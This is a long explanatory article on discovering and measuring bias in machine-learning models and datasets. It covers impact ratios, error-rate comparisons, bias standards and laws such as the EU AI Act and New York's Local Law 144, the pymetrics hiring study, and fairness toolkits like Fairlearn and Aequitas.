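# Finding Bias in AI Models and Datasets: Tools, Standards and Manual Annotation

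## What it means to find a bias, and the 2023 verdict that only manual work was available

In machine learning, a bias is a systematic error or difference in a dataset or in the outputs of a model trained on one. A model that analyzes photographs of skin can learn to rely on the black frame that some cameras leave around the picture. A model that ranks job applications can rank them lower for containing a word that appears mostly on women's CVs. Much research covers how to measure biases and remove them once someone has pointed them out, but much less covers how to find a bias in a dataset or model when nobody has said in advance what it is.

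### Error, chance and unfairness

In everyday use, "bias" means something close to "prejudice". Its statistical meaning is narrower and has been used in research for longer. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts statistical bias with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. A bias shifts results in the same direction each time. Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100. If its scores are randomly five points too high or too low, the errors balance out over ten thousand applicants. If the model takes five points off every CV with an employment gap, the errors don't balance out, and scoring more applicants makes the pattern easier to detect.

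Sources disagree about how broadly to define bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, hold that every bias is an error, so a real and well-studied difference between two populations is not a bias, however unfair it may be. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By that definition, no classifier could work without bias, since its job is to tell things apart. The broader definition is more practical for finding bias, because a difference is visible in the outputs straight away, while calling it an error requires knowing the right answer, which may come late or never.

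Finding a bias is separate from judging whether it is unfair. ISO/IEC deliberately leaves "fairness" undefined because opinions about what is fair vary between cultures, generations and political camps. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) likewise use "bias" for a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and leave the question of whether the shift is wrong to a later audit.

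A system can be accurate and still unfair. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes healthcare algorithms that predict what a patient will cost. These predictions can be unbiased as estimates of cost but misleading as a measure of how ill the patient is. Minority patients with worse access to care spend less on it than equally ill patients with better access, so they look healthier than they are. Comparing the predicted costs with the actual costs would not reveal this bias.

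A bias can also be harmless. In an example from ISO/IEC, the vision system of a self-driving car systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which harms nobody as long as the car avoids both equally strongly.

### A model that screens job applicants

A company might train a model on ten years of old job applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. The applications are the dataset, and the invitation is the label, the answer the model learns to predict. The model is the program this training produces, and it scores new applications. Every recorded property of an application is an attribute, such as years of experience, university, postcode or even the file type of the CV. An attribute that places the applicant in a social group, such as sex or ethnicity, is a group label, and the company may not hold any. A slice is a subset of the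 data that can be described in words, such as applicants with a foreign degree and less than two years' experience. Slices need not match social groups, and a model can fail badly on a slice that appears in no law or checklist.

Deleting the column for sex often fails to remove sex bias because of proxies, which are attributes that can stand in for another because they correlate with it. ISO/IEC gives the example of an algorithm that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages carers returning to work.

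Amazon ran into this problem with a recruiting tool. Its specialists had been building programs since 2014 that rated applicants from one to five stars, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", which may have appeared in the name of a women's college or organisation, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon became aware of this in 2015 and edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral, but this dealt only with the proxies it knew about. By early 2017 it had abandoned the tool because it could not ensure that the tool would not learn other ways to discriminate.

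*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes measuring how much proxy information a dataset contains by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the others. If that model guesses an applicant's sex much better than chance, the remaining columns still carry information about sex. The test needs the true sex of at least some applicants, so a company with no group labels cannot run it.

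A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no bearing on the real task. Suppose most of the people the company invited came through one recruitment agency, which prints its logo on every CV. The logo then predicts an invitation. A model that relies on it will do well on the old applications and equally well on any test set drawn from the same files, so a good test score doesn't rule out a shortcut. Training can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski illustrate this with a dataset of cats and dogs in which 70% of the animals on grass are dogs; the trained model labels 85% of the animals on grass as dogs.

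### Putting a number on a disparity

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The model selects 300 from group A, a selection rate of 50%, and 120 from group B, a rate of 30%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Schwartz and colleagues note that US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the model would have had to select 40% of group B, or 160 people, which is forty more than it chose.

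Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of twenty percentage points, because random variation between groups of this size would typically produce a gap of about three. The ratio alone cannot rule out chance. Selecting five out of ten from one group and three out of ten from another also gives 0.6, but with groups that small it is almost no evidence of a real difference.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the model makes mistakes. To find out, one needs to know which applicants were suitable, and then compare error rates across groups: the share of suitable applicants the model rejects, and the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. The error-rate difference is one group's rate minus the other's. The table gives two invented situations that both produce exactly the selections above.

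| | Group A (600 applicants) | Group B (400 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal error rates** | | |
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable but rejected | 30 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Unsuitable but selected | 30 of 300 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| **Unequal error rates** | | |
| Suitable applicants | 320 | 150 |
| Suitable but rejected | 48 (15%) | 45 (30%) |
| Unsuitable but selected | 28 of 280 (10%) | 15 of 250 (6%) |

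When the error rates are equal, the whole gap in selection comes from the different numbers of suitable applicants. When they are unequal, the model rejects suitable members of group B twice as often, a difference of 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.6 in both cases. This comparison assumes that the records of suitability are correct. If the company's recruiters had always undervalued group B, the equal error rates could be an artefact of their records.

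Whether a model appears biased can depend on which error rate is used. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who had not gone on to reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered with figures of 37% and 41%. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, who reproduce both tables, side with Northpointe and call the affair an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within subgroups changes when they are pooled. A simpler explanation is that ProPublica divided by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided by everyone whom the tool had rated high-risk, so both sets of figures can be right.

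### When nobody has named the groups

All of that arithmetic is bias measurement, which puts a number on a bias that somebody has already named, in this case by deciding to compare groups A and B. Bias discovery means finding a bias that nobody had named, and most available tools do not attempt it. Arcuschin and colleagues observe that existing bias evaluations typically need predefined categories and hand-crafted datasets. Shen and colleagues write that researchers know how to measure imbalance if they have group labels. They list as unsolved the question of what a system should log now so that an auditor can later check how it treated a demographic group that nobody had in mind.

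Testing every slice of a dataset would produce many false positives. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, fixed three at a time, define 32,480 slices. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an unbiased model would look biased on roughly 1,600 of them. Statistical corrections can reduce these false positives, but they also miss weaker effects.

A worse problem is that the table may not include the attribute that matters. The company in the example has no column for the agency's logo. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) worked with 58,658 images of faces, most of them from the film database IMDB. They found that actors wore glasses more often than actresses, so a model could use glasses as a clue to sex. But the images were labelled only "male" or "female", and no formula can compare faces with and without glasses until a person or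 program has marked which are which. Attaching labels to data items by judgement is called annotation.

### The 2023 survey and its verdict

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, both at the Gdańsk University of Technology, wrote their survey because they thought fairness researchers had lost sight of where biases come from. They describe more than forty potential sources and arrange them by six stages of a project: literature review, data collection, data analysis, model selection and training, interpretation of the results, and publication. Some have little to do with models, such as funding bias, where researchers report what suits their sponsor. Others are in the data itself. The app for the Open Litter Map, a collection of litter photographs from volunteers, was at first only in English, so most of the pictures came from the UK, and a careless analyst could conclude that the UK has more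 litter than India.

In one of their examples of successful discovery, a team training a model to diagnose breast cancer from mammograms got unexpectedly high results, so it inspected the images manually. Near the edges of some images it found bright white pixels, caused by a misaligned collimator, the part of the machine that shapes the X-ray beam. These pixels appeared only in images from cancer patients. Cancer cases were rarer, so the team had gathered them over a wider range of years, and the machine's calibration had probably varied in that time. Using the pixels as a shortcut raised the model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. Radiologists often overlook such marks, and there was no reason to expect a comparison of social groups to reveal this one.

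The survey briefly reviews four methods of detecting bias and finds a drawback in each. Heatmaps show the image regions behind a prediction, but they sometimes mislead. Clustering these heatmaps across a whole dataset still requires a person to review the clusters. Generative models can alter one feature of an input, but the images they produce can contain hidden confounders. A second network can read a trained model's weights for signs of bias, but it needs training examples of biases before it can recognise any. The survey concludes that anyone who wants to discover a bias in a model or dataset has "no guidelines or widely used algorithms" to turn to, and that the "only available option is manual annotation and manual data inspecting."

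Taken literally, this is too strong. Two years earlier, ISO/IEC had published what it called current best practices for detecting and treating bias, although its chapter on assessment is largely about measurement, using metrics for comparing groups. The second sentence also fits poorly after a list of methods that are at least partly automatic. It makes more sense as a claim about the whole process of discovery, in which tools could help a person look for biases but could not replace that person. Read that way, the verdict was defensible in 2023, and part of it still holds. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), methods that cluster explanation maps or use vision-language models to propose candidate biases still often require manual validation.

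About a page before concluding that only manual work was available, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski write that manual annotation or inspection may not be feasible for the datasets used in deep learning, such as ImageNet, with over 14 million images, or Amazon Reviews, with over 82 million texts. At ten seconds an image, one pass through ImageNet would take a single person about nineteen years of full-time work, and that person would be looking only for what had seemed worth looking for at the start.

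In their own experiments that year, the two authors and Ferlin labelled a sample by hand, about 2,000 of 33,126 photographs of skin lesions, or 6%. For each artefact, such as a black frame or a ruler mark, they worked out how often it appeared among the benign lesions and among the malignant ones, and divided one share by the other. A ratio near one means that the artefact is about equally common in both classes and gives the model little to exploit. This works well for frames and rulers, which are common. A mark that appears on one image in a thousand would turn up about twice in such a sample, which is far too few for a meaningful ratio. For the faces, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues could cover the whole dataset because a trained detector did the labelling, but they had to know they were looking for glasses before they could choose the detector.

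## What standards and laws tell an auditor to do

An auditor checking the company's hiring model can look for instructions in several documents. NIST SP 1270, by Schwartz and colleagues, is a guide to managing bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a report on bias, and a later companion, TS 12791, covers its treatment. The engineers' association IEEE has its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024, and European standards bodies are drafting another, prEN 18283, to accompany the EU's AI Act. Article 10 of the AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools also create legal duties.

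The table compares the standards and laws on three points: whether they describe how to find a bias that nobody has named, which measures they give, and whether they set a threshold above which a disparity is unacceptable.

| Document | Finding an unnamed bias | Measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1270 (2022) | Advice on who should look | None required | None of its own |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | A list of common sources of bias | Several comparisons between groups | None |
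| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | No; covers treatment | Techniques for reducing bias | None |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | A process for considering and recording possible biases | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| prEN 18283 | "Assessment" of bias in data and models | Still in draft | Still in draft |
| AI Act, Article 10 | A duty to examine data, without a method | None | None |
| Local Law 144 | No | Impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined | None |

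### The voluntary standards

Schwartz and colleagues sort biases into three kinds. Systemic biases come from institutions and their history, statistical and computational biases from unrepresentative data or poor modelling, and human biases from the people who build or use a system. They argue that technical work concentrates on the statistical kind and neglects the other two. Their advice is mostly organisational, such as involving the people a system affects and encouraging staff to challenge design decisions. This could well uncover a bias nobody had named. For example, a recruiter might know at once why so many successful CVs carry the same agency's logo. But the auditor still has to work out how to look for bias.

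ISO/IEC's TR 24027 is more use to someone who already has groups to compare. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the European edition, covers every phase of a system's life, from data collection to use. (CEN and CENELEC are two European standards organisations that work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21.) The measures in the report are easiest to explain with the hiring model:

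- Demographic parity holds if the model selects the same share of each group. The impact ratio expresses how far a model falls short of it.
- Equality of opportunity holds if suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in each group.
- Predictive equality holds if unsuitable applicants have the same chance of selection in each group.
- Equalised odds holds if both of these chances are the same in each group.

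In the earlier example, the hiring round with equal error rates satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, so an auditor who is free to choose the measure can decide whether the round passes.

TR 24027 also lists where biases come from: human habits of thought, the data, and engineering decisions such as which features to include. This list is the closest thing to a search procedure in any published standard. An auditor who works through it can find a bias that nobody had named in the dataset, as long as that type of bias is on the list. For example, an entry on uneven data collection might have led the mammogram team to ask why its cancer images spanned more years than the others, but it would not have led them to the white pixels at the edges.

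CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024) is useful only after an auditor has searched for bias. It provides techniques for reducing unwanted bias in classification, where a model assigns items to categories, and regression, where it predicts a number. A language model that writes free-text assessments of applicants would largely fall outside that scope. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, points out that the documents it discusses are technical recommendations and specifications, which do not have the status of full standards.

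IEEE 7003-2024 has that status, but it regulates the process. Its central element is a "bias profile", a record that the developer keeps throughout the system's life. It covers whom the system affects, how well the data represent them, which risks the team considered and what it decided. An auditor can use a good profile to check whether the team considered a given bias, but not to find biases that nobody on the team thought of.

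### Europe's duty to examine data

The AI Act makes looking for bias a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. Article 10(2)(f) requires them to examine their training and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified in this examination. A 2026 amendment, Article 4a, permits the use of sensitive personal data for this work under strict conditions.

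The duty goes beyond comparing named groups. "Possible biases" can include biases nobody has yet suspected, and a shortcut that makes a cancer detector miss tumours would count because it affects health. But the Act does not specify how many records a provider must inspect, for which attributes, or when it may stop. Article 10(3) is similarly unspecific. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes its requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. Davenport convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for turning such phrases into technical requirements.

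EU product law usually settles details of this kind through harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, a committee drafts it, and national standards bodies and the public comment on it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance by other means. In practice, the standard is likely to determine what counts as an adequate examination for bias.

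For bias, that standard is prEN 18283, which was still unfinished in early December 2026. Work began in November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of DIN, the German standards institute. The committee circulated a working draft in March 2026 for five weeks of comment, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed the standard as under development. DIN dates the draft standard, the version for public comment, to November 2026, but that date alone does not prove that the comment period has opened.

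The draft's stated scope is to define "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or test a system, and bias from design choices such as the algorithm. It includes bias that the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system, do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the requirements follow the specification closely, a provider could comply by checking only the biases it had already listed, and miss others. For example, a company's specification for its hiring model might rule out differences by sex and ethnicity, but it is unlikely to mention an agency's logo. CEN-CENELEC report that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) responded to the working draft with proposals for more guidance on mitigating biases.

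In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the public comment stage, called the Enquiry, has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version, so critics of the draft may have to wait for a second edition. The Enquiry is also the main chance for outsiders to take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that it is open to stakeholders who do not belong to a national standards body.

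Another standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives an idea of how long the rest could take. It was about to enter its Enquiry in late October 2025. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it passed its formal vote on 11 June 2026 but was listed as "Not Harmonized", so it did not yet confer a presumption of conformity. If prEN 18283 began its Enquiry in November 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would be approved around the middle of 2027, and the Commission would still have to accept it.

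The EU has already postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in standards, other guidance and the appointment of national authorities. If a system is already on the market before the relevant date, its provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A provider that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go years without having to examine the tool's data.

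### New York's fixed calculation

New York City, by contrast, specifies the calculations an auditor must perform. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

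The city's rules set out the minimum an audit must contain. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. Many tools give only a score, and for these the impact ratio compares scoring rates instead. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample.

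Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can mislead when the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose a tool scores 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and 318 from A and 182 from B score above the median. The scoring rates are 53% and 45.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.86. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers, 80 from A and 20 from B, the selection rates are 13.3% and 5%, and the ratio falls to 0.375. The audit summary would have to report only the 0.86.

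Local Law 144 specifies the calculation but sets no pass mark. Under it, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination law may still apply. The auditor does not have to compare error rates, test whether a gap could be due to chance, or look at age or disability, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the audit may go further. Even this detailed rule leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

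Software can do a fixed calculation, which is an advantage. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate the tests. Automating them exposed problems with the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. Automation does not broaden the audit, which still misses any bias outside the prescribed categories.

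Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen in the law's first six months, and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Consumer Reports, which contributed to the study, presents it in *New Research* as evidence that the law is falling short of its goals. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart from violations.

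The city has done little to tell them apart either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

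### What a pooled ratio can hide

Better enforcement would not fix a calculation that uses the wrong unit. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from random people in its database. Some positions shared a model. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

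Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the applications for all positions and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the usual threshold of 0.8.

US guidance, however, applies the test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a ratio for every position with enough data, and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For significance they used this formula:

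z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is roughly the gap that chance would typically produce, and the test requires the actual gap to be at least 1.96 times as large. The first section gave two examples with an impact ratio of 0.6. The one with hundreds of applicants in each group has a z of 6.3, while the one with ten in each group has a z of only 0.9.

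Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants after a correction for testing so many positions. Without the correction, 136 did. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates.

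The pooled figure can look acceptable even when the ratio for one position is low. In a hypothetical audit, ten positions each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model selects 50 from each group for nine of the positions, and 50 from A and 20 from B for the tenth. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.4 for the tenth position. Across all ten, the model selects 500 from A and 470 from B, a ratio of 0.94.

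The pooled analysis was the vendor's own research, so the study does not show that a tool passed an audit under Local Law 144 and then failed a stricter one. But the same problem could arise under the New York law. Its guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of it. In their own data, about 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions, though applicants who state their race may also differ from those who do not.

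The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model that passes a test before release can therefore still fail it in use. In this case, the applicants may have differed from the people in the data used for the earlier check.

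Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were rejected by every model, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Comparing social groups would not reveal this pattern. The researchers compared their result with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which did not share a single screening vendor. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

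The excess at pymetrics probably arises because its models reuse an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and often weigh them in similar ways. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The study had no independent measure of ability, so it cannot establish whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Most auditors cannot look for this pattern, because it only appears in data that follow the same person across many employers.

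### How specific a standard should be

There are good reasons to keep standards general. The right measure depends on the use. In cancer screening a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, while in hiring both kinds of error can wrong an applicant. Some measures also conflict when groups differ in the outcome the model predicts, so a standard that required all of them would then be impossible to meet. And setting a threshold is a political decision about how much inequality to tolerate, because there is no statistical reason to accept 0.8 and reject 0.79.

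It is also unclear who should make such decisions. *Standardised bias?* questions whether it is feasible or legitimate for European standards bodies to settle matters of fundamental rights. Their work is hard for outsiders to follow, which makes their committees a poor place to decide how large a gap between ethnic groups the law should accept. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent.

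The objection to general standards is that they give the auditor no procedure to follow. An auditor who must "examine" data for "possible biases" could spend an afternoon or a year on it, and would struggle to prove that either was enough. Two competent auditors could examine the same hiring model and reach different conclusions, and the company could choose the one likely to look less closely. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists threshold-based standards and putting requirements into operation among the main challenges of standardisation under the AI Act.

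The objection is stronger, because the arguments for keeping standards general are mostly about thresholds and the choice of measure, and much of a search procedure involves neither. A standard could require an auditor to inspect a random sample of a stated size and report what that sample could have missed. For example, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mark that appears on one image in a thousand, an auditor has to inspect about 3,000 images. That figure is the same for skin lesions and CVs, and it doesn't depend on a political decision. A standard could also require auditors to list the attributes they checked, correct for the number of comparisons they made, and report results for each job or hospital separately.

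Somebody would still have to decide which attributes are worth marking in those 3,000 images. Detailed rules can also be wrong, and then every audit repeats the mistake. But they are much easier to correct than an instruction to consider bias throughout the life cycle. Local Law 144 may contain such a mistake, if its guidance does lead auditors to pool different jobs. Because New York wrote its calculation down, Bommasani and colleagues could identify the flaw and recommend measuring adverse impact for each position.

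## Fairness toolkits and the group labels they need

Software can calculate bias metrics, but users still have to choose which groups to compare. Four of the best-known free toolkits date from 2018: AI Fairness 360 from IBM, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, Aequitas from the University of Chicago, and Google's What-If Tool. Any of them can compare groups in seconds if the data has a column that records each person's group. Many auditors don't have that column, and every way of filling it in introduces its own errors.

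### What goes in and what comes out

An Aequitas audit starts from a table with one row per person. According to *Aequitas*, the toolkit's page on PyPI (the main index of Python software), the table must include the true outcome, the model's output and at least one "sensitive attribute", such as sex. In the hiring example, the true outcome is whether the applicant was suitable. Fairlearn takes the same information as three lists. Functions in AI Fairness 360 also take a protected attribute, according to its release notes on SourceForge.

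The What-If Tool takes the model itself along with a dataset. Google's *The What-If Tool* (2018) describes it as a way to examine a model without writing code. Users can compare results across subsets of the data. They can also edit an example and rerun the model on it, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *What-if tool*. For example, an auditor could change the university on one CV and see whether the score changes. This is a paired test, which compares a model's outputs for two inputs that differ in one attribute.

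| Toolkit | The user supplies | The toolkit returns | Latest release found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Data or predictions, true outcomes, protected attribute | Differences and ratios between groups | April 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Predictions, true outcomes, group labels | A value for each group, or the largest gap between groups | June 2026 |
| Aequitas | Model outputs, true outcomes, group labels | A value for each group, and its ratio to a reference group | January 2024 |
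| What-If Tool | A model, a dataset, an attribute to split by | Charts and measures for each subset, and new predictions for edited examples | October 2021 |

Two of the most common outputs are the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model selects a person, Y = 1 that the person is suitable, and G = g that the person belongs to group g. The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest:

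max P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)

For equalised odds, the software calculates the same kind of gap twice, once among suitable people (y = 1) and once among unsuitable people (y = 0):

Δ(y) = max P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g)

The equalised odds difference is the larger of Δ(1) and Δ(0). A value of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest gap possible.

The hiring model selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so its demographic parity difference is 0.20. Its equalised odds difference was 0 when both groups had the same error rates. In the case with unequal error rates, the model selected 85% of suitable applicants from A and 70% from B, a gap of 0.15, while the gap among unsuitable applicants was 0.04. The equalised odds difference would then be 0.15, the larger of the two gaps.

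Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, runs both functions on 18 invented people in three groups. Sorting them by group shows where the results come from:

| Group | People | Selected | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| b | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
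| c | 8 | 4 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The demographic parity difference is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The equalised odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value, but it depends on just three people: the two unsuitable members of group a and the one unsuitable member of group b. If the model had also selected that person from group b, the difference would have been 0.33. The function returns only the number, without the sample size, so a user who doesn't check the counts could take 1.0 as a sign of severe bias.

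The choice of measure can also mislead. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, tried the web version of Aequitas on the Adult Income dataset, a standard test in which a model predicts whether someone has a high income. The user chooses the sensitive attributes, a reference group for each, a measure and a tolerance, and the program passes or fails every other group. One measure, "equal parity", compares how many people the model selects from each group, regardless of the group's size. American Indians scored 0.01 on it relative to white people, mostly because the dataset contains so few American Indians.

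Fairlearn's developers also warn against the popular practice of using their software to call a model fair if its ratio of selection rates is above 0.8. They write that the four-fifths rule "has no validity" outside US employment law, and that even within that law a ratio below 0.8 is only preliminary evidence of discrimination.

A pooled ratio can hide disparities in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. It can also show a disparity that mostly disappears when the figures are split. In Fairlearn's example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of men than of women to its graduate schools in 1973, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women and six showed one against men. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Fairlearn can split the figures by department, but only if the user supplies that column and thinks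 to request the split.

### The user has to suspect the group first

Someone has to choose an attribute before making any of these comparisons. It doesn't have to be a social group, because the software treats all columns alike. Suppose someone at the company marks the 200 CVs that carry the recruitment agency's logo and finds that the model selected 150 of them and 270 of the other 800. Fairlearn would report selection rates of 75% and 34% and a difference of 0.41, far larger than the gap between groups A and B. The calculation is simple, but someone has to think of adding the logo column first, because the toolkit can't generate ideas for new columns.

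AI Fairness 360 is a partial exception because one of its metrics doesn't require the user to name a subgroup. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a copy of the toolkit's documentation in an index of open-source software, lists this metric as a "bias scan". It searches combinations of recorded attributes for subgroups on which the predictions are very inaccurate. It cannot find a bias linked to an attribute that nobody recorded.

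The toolkits also differ in how much they flag for the user. The What-If Tool calculates measures for each group but leaves the user to spot problems, while Aequitas marks problem values in red. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether such differences affect how people detect bias. They built two prototypes and had 16 people use both to audit fictitious models that rated employees. One prototype displayed every measure and highlighted the statistically significant gaps. The other listed only those gaps, and users had to click to see the rest.

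Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software had not flagged, but they tended to give these less thought when using the list of flags. The list seems to have narrowed their search, although some might hope that automatic flags would widen it. This result is tentative because there were only 16 participants.

### Which toolkits are still maintained

Fairlearn appears to be the only one of the four with a recent release. piwheels' *fairlearn*, a Python package repository page, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026 and the previous version to October 2025. The newest version of AI Fairness 360 listed in piwheels' *aif360* is from 8 April 2024. Ecosyste.ms counted about 21,600 downloads of AI Fairness 360 in a month but only two changes to its code in a year, so people were still using it after development had nearly stopped.

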